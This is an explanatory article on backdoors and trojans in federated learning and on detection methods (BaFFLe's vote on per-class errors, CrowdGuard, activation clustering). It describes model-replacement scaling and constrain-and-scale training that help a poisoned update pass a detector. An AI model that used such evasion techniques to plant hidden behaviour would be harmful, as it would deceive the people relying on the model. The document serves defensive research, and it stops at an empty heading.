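# Tuning validation functions to detect trojans and specific attacks in federated learning

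## Federated learning, semantic backdoors and trojans

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the devices or organisations holding them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word, for example, learns best from what people actually type, but that text includes passwords. So each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model changes to a central server, which averages them to update the shared model.

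Because of this privacy, the server cannot check what any client trained on. A malicious client can try to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that makes the model give a label chosen by the attacker, called the target label, to inputs the attacker has also chosen, while it treats all other inputs normally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars as birds whenever the car stood in front of a striped wall. The classifier worked as well as before on other pictures.

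In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) proposed that clients use a validation function to test each new model before the server adopts it. They built one for backdoors whose inputs occur naturally, like the striped walls, and conjectured that others, tuned to particular attack strategies or other kinds of backdoor, could work as well. Trojans are the hard case for this conjecture because they respond only to inputs carrying an artificial trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels, that doesn't appear in any honest client's photos.

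### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model, G. Client i trains G on its own data for a few passes and ends up with a local model, Lᵢ. It returns the update Lᵢ − G, a long list of numbers recording how far training moved each of the model's parameters. The server then combines the updates. In the notation of Andreina and colleagues, with N clients in total and n of them selected for the round, the next global model is

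G′ = G + (λ/N) × [(L₁ − G) + (L₂ − G) + … + (Lₙ − G)]

The factor λ is the global learning rate. If λ equals N/n, G′ is the average of the n local models; a smaller λ moves the global model only part of the way towards that average. For images, Bagdasaryan and colleagues selected ten of 100 clients and set λ = 1, so each selected client's update has a weight of 1/100.

McMahan and colleagues weighted the average by each client's number of training examples. Several later studies of backdoors weight every client equally, because a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a benchmark of attacks and defences.

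Training runs for thousands of rounds and often continues after the model is in use, so an attacker who misses one round can wait for another.

### What the server cannot see

Model updates leak information about the data used to compute them. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give the example of a keyboard model with separate parameters for each word in its vocabulary. Anyone who can see which parameters changed can tell which words the user typed. They propose secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update.

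At the core of the protocol, every pair of clients privately agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients hold the values 4, 7 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. The first and second clients agree on 30, the first and third on 55, and the second and third on 48. The first client sends 4 + 30 + 55 = 89. The second sends 7 − 30 + 48 = 25. The third sends 1 − 55 − 48 = −102, which is 98 modulo 100. Each of these looks random to the server, but they add up to 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the sum of 4, 7 and 1. The full protocol masks every parameter this way and includes a step that recovers the sum even if up to a third of the clients drop out halfway.

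With secure aggregation, the server can no longer compare clients' updates, discard an outlier, or find out afterwards who sent it. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes secure aggregation as widely adopted, so this problem is not unusual. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes more generally that stronger privacy often removes the observations that a filter needs. Much of the research on detection avoids the problem. Dao and colleagues, for instance, give the server in their benchmark a full view of every client's update but no clean data to test models on. In BaFFLe, nobody inspects individual updates. Instead, clients' private data are used to test the new global model, which is the only thing that secure aggregation leaves visible.

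Even a server that could read every update would struggle to pick out malicious ones, because honest updates differ so much. Clients' data are not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), meaning that the samples don't all come independently from the same distribution. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. McMahan and colleagues note that the average loss on one client's data could be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the average loss on everyone's. Experimenters imitate this variation by dividing the images of each class among clients in random, unequal shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose single parameter sets how unequal the shares are. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set it to 0.9, while Dao and colleagues used 0.5, which makes the shares more unequal.

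Local models trained on such data drift away from the global model and from one another. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that the server should accept these unusual updates, because learning from unusual clients is the purpose of federated learning, and that a poisoned update can go unnoticed among them. A detector strict enough to catch it will then also flag clean updates as poisoned. *FedSurrogate* (2026) finds that current defences that do not rely on restrictive assumptions about the clients still tend to produce so many false positives that the model's accuracy suffers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, likewise concludes that non-IID data both amplify poisoning and undermine the conventional defences against it.

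### How one client plants a backdoor

The obvious backdoor attack, in which a client trains on mislabelled pictures and submits its update like everyone else, is weak because that update is only a small fraction of one training step. The other clients' updates dilute it, and later rounds remove what is left. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this with a single client in a single round, the model did not learn the backdoor.

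To make the backdoor survive averaging, the attacker trains a model X that contains it and is otherwise accurate, then multiplies the difference between X and the current global model G by about as much as averaging will shrink it before sending the update. If each update has a weight of one hundredth, the attacker multiplies by a hundred. Once training has nearly converged, the honest clients' updates do little to offset the attacker's because, as *Attack of the Tails* (2020) explains, each honest client returns a model close to the one it received. The new global model is therefore close to X, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues call the attack model replacement.

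They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. One scaled update in one round raised the backdoor accuracy (the share of backdoor inputs that receive the target label) to almost 100% without changing the main-task accuracy (the share of ordinary inputs classified correctly). In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 malicious participants were enough to reach 50% backdoor accuracy, whereas plain data poisoning needed 400.

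An update a hundred times too large is easy to spot if anyone can inspect it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) discusses an early defence called norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update whose overall size exceeds a fixed bound. This works very well against crude scaling. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Dao and colleagues, scaled updates sent in a single round gave 99.4% backdoor accuracy under plain averaging and 0.0% under clipping. The same researchers also let attackers who held 10% of the clients poison without scaling, whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds. For a fixed pixel pattern, backdoor accuracy near the end averaged 58.2% under plain averaging and 48.9% under clipping. A backdoor can therefore build up gradually, and a test that looks for a sudden change between rounds may find very little.

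The attacker can also prepare for the detector. Training a model means minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model makes mistakes. In a technique that Bagdasaryan and colleagues named constrain-and-scale, the attacker minimises a mixture:

loss = α × (classification loss) + (1 − α) × (anomaly penalty)

The classification loss covers both the ordinary task and the backdoor. The penalty represents whatever the detector measures, such as the distance between the submitted model and the global one, and α sets how much weight the attacker gives to accuracy relative to looking normal. The attacker then trains the model to carry the backdoor and also pass inspection. An attacker who knows the detector and shapes the attack to fit it is called an adaptive attacker.

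A detector therefore seems to be only as good as the part of its score that the attacker cannot compute. The attacker can easily compute the distance between two sets of parameters because it holds both. Computing a model's performance on other people's private photographs is much harder, and Andreina and colleagues base their case against adaptive attackers on this difficulty.

### Semantic backdoors, trojans and label flipping

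None of this depends on which inputs trigger the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used model replacement to plant backdoors triggered by a pixel pattern as readily as ones triggered by a striped wall. But the choice of inputs is almost the whole problem for a defender who tests the model on ordinary data.

In the first version of the BaFFLe paper, from November 2020, Andreina and colleagues separate two kinds of backdoor by probability. Let D be the natural distribution, from which ordinary inputs come, and let B be the set of backdoor inputs, those to which the attacker wants the model to give the target label. For an input x drawn at random from D:

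- semantic backdoor: Pr[x ∈ B] > 0
- trojan: Pr[x ∈ B] = 0

They also describe how each attacker obtains backdoor inputs. The semantic attacker selects natural inputs that have the wanted feature, while the trojan attacker generates inputs with an algorithm that takes a secret key. One can think of the key as the trigger itself, which specifies the pixels to change and their new values. Anyone with the key can turn any picture into a backdoor input, but years of collecting photographs without it may not turn up a single one.

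A trojan lets the attacker decide exactly when the model fails, but someone has to tamper with the input every time. A semantic backdoor is triggered by unmodified inputs, which is why Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it more powerful. They imagine a backdoored model that reads a certain advertisement as a stop sign, so that every car running the model makes the mistake at every such billboard.

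Möllering's *Thwarting Semantic Backdoor Attacks in Privacy Preserving Federated Learning*, a 2019 master's thesis written at NEC Laboratories Europe, contains an earlier set of definitions. Möllering later co-authored BaFFLe, whose definitions use a distribution instead of the thesis's finite datasets. In the thesis, both kinds of backdoored model must perform about as well as a clean model on the test data and must give the target label to nearly all of the attacker's inputs. The backdoor is semantic if all of the attacker's inputs lie within the combined training and test data, and a trojan if none of them do.

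Möllering adds a third type, label flipping, in which the model mislabels an entire class (for example, it labels every car a bird) and treats the other classes normally. This type is the easiest to notice because mislabeling one of ten equally common classes lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Möllering observes that an ordinary accuracy check already catches it.

The two sets of definitions mostly agree, but they differ in cases that matter for detection. Suppose the attacker's feature is a purple car and the dataset contains no purple cars. Under Möllering's dataset-based definition, the backdoor is a trojan, even though purple cars exist. Under the probability-based definition of Andreina and colleagues, it is semantic, which seems better because a client might photograph a purple car later. Möllering's definition also has no category for a backdoor with some inputs inside the dataset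 and some outside it. The weakness of the probability-based definition is that "probability zero" is an idealisation. A scratch on a lens could in principle reproduce a small pixel pattern, and a natural input can be so rare that in practice it behaves like a trojan's.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who wrote before either, drew the line differently again. They call a backdoor semantic if nobody has to alter the digital image, and they include features that only the attacker can bring about, such as a special hat. If nobody else ever wears that hat, the later definition makes it a trojan. The later definition is the useful one for testing models, because a validator wants to know whether the backdoor input will turn up in its data, regardless of whether the attacker made it with a hat or an image editor.

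### How often a client meets a backdoor input

Suppose that one natural input in 200 is a backdoor input, and that a client holds 500 images for validation. If each image is an independent draw from the natural distribution, the chance that the client holds no backdoor input at all is

(1 − 1/200)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. For a trojan the chance is 100%, and a larger dataset does not lower it. The same sum for other cases shows how wide the range is:

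| Backdoor | Share of natural inputs | Expected number among 500 images | Chance of holding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, one of ten equal classes | 1 in 10 | 50 | practically 0% |
| Semantic backdoor in the example | 1 in 200 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Cars before striped walls in CIFAR-10 | about 1 in 4,200 | 0.12 | 89% |
| Trojan | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The third row assumes that the 12 such pictures Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in CIFAR-10 all belong to its 50,000 training images. (They also used 30 green cars and 21 cars with racing stripes.) The figure of 500 is also realistic, because 100 clients sharing those 50,000 images would get 500 each on average, and Dao and colleagues cap their clients at the same number. One in 200 is therefore generous to the defender, since the best-known semantic backdoor in this literature would be missing from most clients' data.

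The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because non-IID data violate it. If the cars in front of striped walls all belong to people on one street, a few clients hold many pictures of them and the rest hold none. Adding validators then helps only if the server happens to pick someone from that street, but it never helps in this way against a trojan.

Even a client that holds a backdoor input may not notice the attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% accuracy gets about 40 of 500 pictures wrong. If a backdoor adds two or three more mistakes, nothing distinguishes them from the ordinary ones. Backdoor accuracy would reveal the attack, but as Andreina and colleagues note, only the attacker can measure it, because only the attacker knows the set B. Researchers can report it because they simulate both the attacker and the defender. In *SoK*, a review of attacks that split a trigger among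 several clients, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) compute it on triggered test inputs whose true label is not the target, so that a bird correctly labelled "bird" does not count as a success.

### The validation function

Andreina and colleagues define a test that takes the new global model, a history of models that the server recently accepted, and the labelled data of whoever is running the test. It returns 0 for clean or 1 for poisoned. A false positive rejects a clean model and wastes a round of honest training, while a false negative lets a poisoned model through.

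The designer of a validation function has a good deal of freedom. The function receives the whole model, so it can examine the parameters, hidden-layer activity and output labels. It can also run the model on altered or invented inputs. It can use the older models to estimate how much change is normal from one round to the next, or ignore them. BaFFLe's own function compares error rates class by class, but many other designs are possible.

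That version already works without backdoor inputs. Andreina and colleagues designed their experiments so that no validating client held any, so their test could only have detected a side effect of planting the backdoor, a change in the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. This makes the step from semantic backdoors to trojans look smaller than the definitions suggest. If a test can detect the striped-wall backdoor without pictures of striped walls, perhaps it can detect a backdoor triggered by a patch of pixels in the same way.

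Trojans may be harder for validators to detect than semantic backdoors. To plant the striped-wall backdoor, the attacker has to teach the model to classify some natural images of cars as birds, and validators have natural images of cars, some of which may resemble the attacker's. A trojan's trigger can be unlike anything in a natural image, so the model could in principle learn it without changing how it classifies real photographs. The formal definition doesn't require a trojaned model to differ from a clean one on any natural input.

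In practice the separation is not always clear. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 20,000 clean training images to plant their pixel pattern, because with far fewer the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds, which any validator would notice. An ordinary client does not have nearly that many images, but an attacker may be able to get more elsewhere. And in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, clients with at most 500 training images each did implant a pixel pattern over many rounds.

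So we can't tell from the definitions alone whether a validation function can be tuned to detect trojans. That depends on what training leaves in the model, and on whether the function can measure it using a client's few hundred photographs, none of which contain the trigger.

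## BaFFLe's test of per-class errors

BaFFLe (Backdoor detection via Feedback-based Federated Learning) looks for side effects of a backdoor in the labels that a model gives to ordinary pictures. After each round, a few clients run the new global model on their own labelled data and check whether its mistakes on any class have changed more than usual. They then vote on whether the server should keep the new model. Andreina and colleagues keep the vote separate from the test, so a designer who wants to detect trojans can replace the test without changing anything else.

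### The vote

At the end of a round, the server picks m clients at random to act as validators. It sends each of them the new global model and the last ℓ + 1 models it accepted, where ℓ is the look-back. Each validator runs the validation function on its private data and returns 1 for poisoned or 0 for clean. If the number of validators that return 1 reaches the quorum q, the server discards the new model and starts the next round from the previous one. Andreina and colleagues used ten validators and, for most of their results, a quorum of 5 and a look-back of 20.

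Sending the model history takes a lot of bandwidth. One of the paper's image models takes up about 10 MB, so a history of 20 adds about 200 MB per selected client, or about 20 MB with compression. To save a message, the same clients can validate and train. Each selected client first tests the model it has just received, and trains it only if it passes.

Rejecting a model also discards the honest clients' work for that round. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) notes that this can mean more rounds and more computation. Secure aggregation prevents more targeted responses, such as removing one update or banning its sender, so the attacker may return a few rounds later.

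Voting also gives malicious clients a way to interfere, since some of them will end up as validators. In a round with m validators, t of them malicious, rejecting a model takes q votes. The malicious validators must not be able to reject a clean model by themselves, so t < q. The honest validators must be able to reject a poisoned model without the malicious validators' votes, so q ≤ m − t. With ten validators and a quorum of five, both conditions hold for up to four malicious validators.

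That calculation assumes that honest validators never make mistakes. If a share ρ of them errs, the condition becomes

t + ρ(m − t) < q ≤ (1 − ρ)(m − t)

Suppose two of the ten validators are malicious and two of the eight honest ones err. A clean model then gets at most four rejections and a poisoned one at least six, so a quorum of five or six rejections accepts the first and rejects the second. With three malicious validators and two errors among the seven honest ones, a clean model and a poisoned one can each get five rejections, so no quorum reliably separates them. Andreina and colleagues tried quorums from three to nine but report no experiments in which validators lied.

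Selecting the panel at random makes it less likely that malicious clients will control the vote. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the quorum for rejecting a model is 5, a panel of ten includes enough of them to reject a clean model and waste the round about once in 1,500 rounds. They need six places to protect a poisoned model, which they get about once in 31,000 rounds.

### Errors by class

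The test itself starts by counting mistakes in two ways for each class y:

- source-focused error: of the images whose true label is y, the share that the model labels as something else
- target-focused error: of the images that the model labels y, the share whose true label is something else

A car that the model labels "bird" raises the source-focused error of cars and the target-focused error of birds. For each of these error rates, the validator computes a variation between the last accepted model f and the new model f′:

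v = err(f) − err(f′)

A positive v means the new model makes fewer mistakes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each new model gives 20 variations, which together form a point in 20-dimensional space.

Counting errors by class makes a side effect concentrated in one class easier to see. If a client holds 500 images, 50 of them cars, six extra mistakes on cars lower the model's overall accuracy on the client's data by 1.2 percentage points but raise its error rate on cars by 12 points.

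BaFFLe sets no fixed limit on variation, because how much is suspicious depends on the client and on how stable the model is. With a look-back of 20, the validator has 21 accepted models and computes 20 points from them, one for each step between successive models. The new model adds a 21st point, and the validator checks whether it lies unusually far from the rest.

### The outlier score

To answer this, BaFFLe uses the Local Outlier Factor (LOF). Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, in *LOF* (2000), argued that being an outlier is a matter of degree, and their score measures how isolated a point is compared with its own neighbours. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) sets out the calculation as follows, where d is ordinary distance:

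k-distance(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour

rd(x, x′) = max(k-distance(x′), d(x, x′))

lrd(x) = 1 / (average of rd(x, x′) over the k nearest neighbours x′ of x)

LOF(x) = (average lrd of those neighbours) / lrd(x)

Here, rd is the distance from x to x′, with a minimum so that coincident points don't make a region's density infinite, and lrd is the local density. A point with an LOF near 1 lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' regions, while a much higher LOF means the point is isolated.

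BaFFLe sets k to half the look-back, which is 10 here, and scores each point against the 14 points before it. The threshold is the mean of the last five scores of accepted models. If the new model's score is higher, the validator votes to reject. (The published pseudocode contains an indexing slip: it computes the 21st point and then tests the 20th score. The surrounding text makes clear that the new model's score belongs there.)

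This invented example uses one number instead of 20. A validator holds 50 pictures of cars, so each mistake adds two percentage points to its source-focused error for cars. That error has repeatedly gone through the cycle 8%, 6%, 10%, 10%, 6%, 6%, 8%. The repetition keeps the arithmetic short because any 14 successive variations contain the same values: six zeros, and two each of +2, −2, +4 and −4.

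| Model | Car error | Variation (points) | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, 5 rounds ago | 6% | +2 | 0.97 |
| Accepted, 4 rounds ago | 10% | −4 | 0.97 |
| Accepted, 3 rounds ago | 10% | 0 | 0.89 |
| Accepted, 2 rounds ago | 6% | +4 | 0.97 |
| Accepted, last round | 6% | 0 | 0.89 |
| New model, if poisoned | 18% | −12 | 2.37 |
| New model, if clean | 8% | −2 | 0.97 |

For the poisoned model, the ten nearest earlier variations are the two at −4, the two at −2 and the six at 0. They are 8, 10 and 12 points away respectively, or 10.8 on average, so the local density is 1/10.8 ≈ 0.093. The neighbours' densities average 0.220, so the LOF is 0.220/0.093 ≈ 2.37. This exceeds the threshold of 0.94, the mean of the five accepted scores, so the validator votes to reject the model.

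But it also votes to reject the clean model, because one extra mistake on a car puts that model's score at 0.97, just over the threshold. This would often happen with other clean models too, since a score drawn from the same distribution as five earlier ones will exceed their mean about half the time, or somewhat less often if occasional large scores pull the mean up. In the experiments, a single validator flagged clean models much less often than that. Either real scores are very skewed, or the code behind the results used a more lenient rule than the published one. Anyone reimplementing BaFFLe should check this before attributing false positives to the detector.

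Using all 20 numbers also weakens the signal. If every coordinate fluctuates as much as the car error does here, two clean points typically lie about 15 percentage points apart. A shift of 12 points in one coordinate increases that distance to about 19, so the LOF is roughly 1.3 instead of 2.37. Non-IID data weaken the signal further. If a client has only five pictures of ships, its ship error changes by 20 points whenever the model starts or stops misclassifying one of them, yet BaFFLe gives that coordinate the same weight as the others. Weighting each class by its number of images would probably work better and would require no further knowledge of the attack.

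### What the experiments measured

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe against model replacement on two datasets. For CIFAR-10 they used 100 clients and the striped-wall backdoor. They trained the model for 10,000 clean rounds, until its accuracy was above 90%, and then ran another 50 rounds with poisoned updates in rounds 30, 35 and 40. They compared three arrangements, in which the clients voted, the server tested the model alone on data of its own, or the server's vote was added to the clients'. They also varied the share of the data that the clients held, from 90% to 99%. The results for 90% were:

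| Look-back | False positives: clients | Server alone | Both | False negatives: clients | Server alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% | 19.3% | 2.1% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 11.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0% | 15.8% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

Across all the data splits, at look-backs of 10 and 20, the server alone flagged between 11% and 19% of clean models. With client votes the rate was never above 4.3%. Most of this improvement is what one would expect from counting votes. If validators err independently, the chance that at least five of ten object to a model depends on the chance that each one does:

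| Chance that one validator objects | Chance that at least five of ten object |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 99% |

If each validator had a false-positive rate of 15% to 19%, similar to the server's, the panel's rate would be about 1% to 3%, which is close to what the experiments found. The high detection rates then imply that most validators objected to the poisoned models.

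The look-back strongly affects how many poisoned models BaFFLe misses. With a look-back of 30 and only the clients voting, it missed 60% of them. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a long history contains so many small outliers that a new one no longer stands out. They chose 20 because it best balanced the two kinds of error in these same experiments. A real defender has no labelled attacks to tune the look-back on and would have to simulate some, and the best look-back for simulated attacks may not be the best for the real one.

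The false-negative rates also come from few attacks. All the rates in the table are multiples of 10%, which is consistent with ten injections per setting, though the paper describes three injections in each of five runs, which would make fifteen. A detector that misses one attack in four would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. The false-positive rates appear to come from more data, since those for look-backs of 10 and 20 are consistent with about 140 clean rounds each.

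The second dataset was FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, which Andreina and colleagues divided among 3,550 clients. With a look-back of 20, BaFFLe with client votes made no errors of either kind, and the choice of quorum made no difference because every validator detected the attack. But the attack was label flipping, aimed at the class that the attacker had the most data for. Even a plain accuracy check should detect that, so the result is little evidence that BaFFLe can detect semantic backdoors and no evidence that it can detect trojans.

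With a look-back of 10 on FEMNIST, BaFFLe missed every poisoned model in every arrangement and flagged no clean ones. Andreina and colleagues conclude that the look-back was too short. That may be true, but a short history should make the scores noisy enough to sometimes exceed a threshold made from the average of earlier ones. Flagging nothing, even when a whole class is mislabelled, looks more like the result of a fault in the implementation or an undocumented condition.

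BaFFLe also tests whether its detector works before the model has stabilized. Training started from scratch, with backdoors planted in rounds 100 and 300, the detector switched on after round 500, and further attacks every 15 rounds until round 680. The two early backdoors faded within a round. Once on, the detector caught every injection on CIFAR-10 and all but one on FEMNIST. So the model history doesn't have to be entirely free of backdoors, at least if the model forgets early ones as quickly as it did here.

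A slower attack could be harder to detect. Every injection in these experiments was a scaled update that tried to replace the whole model in a single round. If malicious clients build up a backdoor gradually, as in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, each step that passes the test joins the history and helps define what is normal.

### An attacker who knows the test

Andreina and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knows the look-back and the quorum and has a dataset like any other client's. This attacker trains the poisoned model to misclassify the backdoor inputs while leaving its predictions on clean images unchanged, and submits it only if it passes BaFFLe's test on the attacker's own data. They tested this attack only with the striped-wall backdoor. The same approach cannot work for label flipping, because mislabeling a class changes that class's error rate.

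The paper gives the misses as rates of 0.111 and 0.333, which fit one and three misses out of nine:

| Share of data held by clients | Missed when clients vote | Missed by server alone | Missed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 95% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 99% | 0 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

When the clients voted alone, BaFFLe missed one of 27 adaptive injections and one of 27 ordinary ones, so adapting to the test gave the attacker no measurable advantage. The server alone missed six of 27 adaptive injections and no ordinary ones. These results support the argument that an attacker can pass the test on its own photographs, and perhaps on one other dataset, but not on most clients' data at once.

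However, the margin was thin. Andreina and colleagues recommend a quorum of 5 to 7 validators, and they report that at least five rejected most of the adaptive injections. Their attacker also had only its own data to practise on. An attacker who could collect images resembling many clients' data, which is easy if the task is to recognise cars and birds, would be a harder test of BaFFLe.

### Would it notice a trojan?

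Andreina and colleagues chose per-class errors with semantic backdoors in mind. They write that other validation functions could be optimised for particular attack strategies or "tuned to detect different backdoor types", such as trojans. In the paper's April 2021 version, they also conjecture that "other, dedicated instantiations can be effective in detecting different backdoor types". They tested neither suggestion. They say that because BaFFLe was built for semantic backdoors, "it is not clear whether it could also resist" a trojan attack by Xie and colleagues in which several malicious clients each plant a piece of the trigger.

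The paper's experiments suggest that this overstates how much the type of backdoor matters. No validator held a striped-wall car, so BaFFLe must have caught that backdoor, too, through its side effects on other images. Whether a trojan escapes detection therefore depends on whether its side effects are smaller than those of the striped-wall backdoor.

Trojans may change per-class errors less than semantic backdoors do, though the BaFFLe experiments do not test this. The striped-wall backdoor makes the model misclassify some cars but not others that look similar. Cars in front of fences, blinds or brickwork resemble the targeted ones, so the model will probably misclassify some of them too. Ordinary images have no such resemblance to images with a trojan's patch of coloured pixels. A trojan attacker also has much better training material, because it can add the trigger to any picture and train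 the model on the same car with and without it. The semantic attacker has only the 12 striped-wall cars that Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in CIFAR-10.

A trojan, by contrast, usually has to work on pictures of every class. The model has to learn that a triggered frog, truck or cat is a bird, and if it learns this imprecisely, it may also label many untriggered pictures as birds, as it did when Bagdasaryan and colleagues used too few clean images. BaFFLe's target-focused error for birds would then rise sharply. The striped-wall backdoor might thus add mistakes on one source class, while an imprecisely learned trojan might add mistakes from many classes into one target. A validation function tuned to trojans could give more weight to the target-focused errors.

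Much of what BaFFLe detects may have nothing to do with the backdoor. To illustrate how poisoning changes a model, Andreina and colleagues plot the error rate for class 7 of CIFAR-10, which is horses in the dataset's usual numbering. The backdoor, however, makes the model classify cars as birds. If poisoning visibly changes the model's mistakes on horses, some of the damage must have another cause, and model replacement is a plausible one. In a normal round, the new global model combines updates from ten clients, whose peculiarities partly cancel out. After a successful replacement, it is essentially one client's model, trained on that client's unbalanced data.

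If that is the main side effect, BaFFLe should detect a trojan planted by model replacement about as well as it detects the striped-wall backdoor, and it should be worse at detecting both when the attacker works gradually. One could test this by scaling up an honest client's update by the same factor and checking whether the validators reject the result. Andreina and colleagues don't report such a control. Without it, their results show that BaFFLe detects model replacement carrying a semantic backdoor, but not whether the replacement or the backdoor triggered the detection.

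If trojans do have weaker side effects, the vote won't compensate for that. Each validator sends the server a single bit, so weak evidence does not add up as it would if validators pooled their error counts. If a trojan doubled the chance that any one validator objects, from 15% to 30%, the panel would still accept the model 85% of the time. A lower quorum would help, but it would also produce more false positives and give malicious validators more power.

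### A rerun that went badly

In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2024) object that BaFFLe assumes backdoors change the predicted class of regular data, which a careful attacker tries to avoid. They reran BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 against constrain-and-scale, an attack that trains a model to carry a backdoor while looking normal, and the backdoor accuracy was 80%. Their own detector, which examines the model's hidden layers, found every poisoned model in the same setting and kept the backdoor accuracy at 0%.

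The 80% backdoor accuracy looks like a complete failure, because the main comparison by Rieger and colleagues also reports 80% with no defence. However, the two figures come from different setups and can't be compared directly.

But the conditions of the rerun differed greatly from those in which BaFFLe had done well. Andreina and colleagues started most of their tests after 10,000 clean rounds, and even in their early-round experiment they waited until about round 500. Rieger and colleagues began at round 100 and gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build its history. At that stage an honest update can change the error rates a lot, which makes a poisoned one harder to detect. A backdoor planted so early might also have faded by itself, as the ones planted in rounds 100 and 300 did for Andreina and colleagues, but a single backdoor-accuracy figure isn't enough to tell.

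Other differences may have mattered just as much. In the default setup of *CrowdGuard*, 9 of the 20 clients are malicious, and different clients hold different classes. Rieger and colleagues do not say whether the BaFFLe rerun, which they describe as a separate experiment, used the same setup. If it did, and all 20 clients voted with the nine malicious ones lying, the quorum would have to be 10 or 11, and at least ten of the 11 honest clients would have to recognise the poisoned model. But a client with only pictures of ships can't notice extra mistakes on cars, and its source-focused error for cars is undefined. Rieger and colleagues give neither the quorum they used nor how the malicious clients voted, and they report no false-positive or false-negative rates for BaFFLe.

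The rerun is good evidence that BaFFLe can fail on a young model, but weaker evidence that per-class errors are the wrong thing to measure. It also leaves open whether per-class errors can reveal trojans, because Rieger and colleagues do not name the backdoor they used, and their default is the striped wall. A more informative test would plant the striped wall and a pixel patch in the same mature model, using the same method and share of malicious clients, and compare how many validators object to each.

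## Hidden-layer tests: activation clustering and CrowdGuard

BaFFLe's test uses only the labels that a model outputs, and a careful attacker tries to keep those normal on ordinary pictures. Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before it, and the final layer converts the last set into a label. Two pictures can get the same label through very different activations, and so can one picture in two models. Some detectors look for these differences in the hidden layers, the ones between the input and the output.

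### Finding poisoned pictures in a training set

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) designed a trojan detector for an organisation that trains a model centrally on data it doesn't trust. The attacker can add mislabelled pictures to the data but can't interfere with the training. The organisation holds every picture, including the poisoned ones.

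Suppose the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker on them, labelled as speed limits. The trained model labels a real speed-limit sign correctly because of its speed-limit features. It gives the same label to a stop sign with a sticker because of its stop-sign features together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to be visible in the last hidden layer. Their method, activation clustering, works as follows:

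1. Train the model on all the data, run every training picture through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
2. Group the pictures by the label that the model gives them.
3. Compress each picture's activations to about ten numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent components.
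4. Split each group in two with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each picture to the nearer one.

K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the method needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. The cheapest is to compare their sizes. In the experiments, clean classes split roughly in half, or 70 to 30 at worst, whereas classes with 15% poison split 85 to 15. Another is the silhouette score, which for a single picture is

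(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other pictures in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the other cluster. The average over a class is close to 1 if the clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if k-means has cut a single cloud in two. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.15 or more, but a poisoned class of warning signs scored 0.09, the same as when it was clean.

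The most reliable check Chen and colleagues used was also the slowest. They retrained the model without the suspect cluster, then used the new model to label the images in that cluster. Clean images mostly kept their label, while poisoned images were mostly assigned to their original class.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from clean pictures with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave only 58.6%. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews, and it still worked when Chen and colleagues merged several digits into one class. They suggest that this is because a model must learn to distinguish classes but need not distinguish the varieties within a class.

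Those were fairly easy datasets with conspicuous triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes of a related method that poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors that exist in ordinary models without anyone having planted them. The silhouette scores of clean sets and of sets containing backdoor inputs overlapped almost completely.

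### A negative result for semantic backdoors

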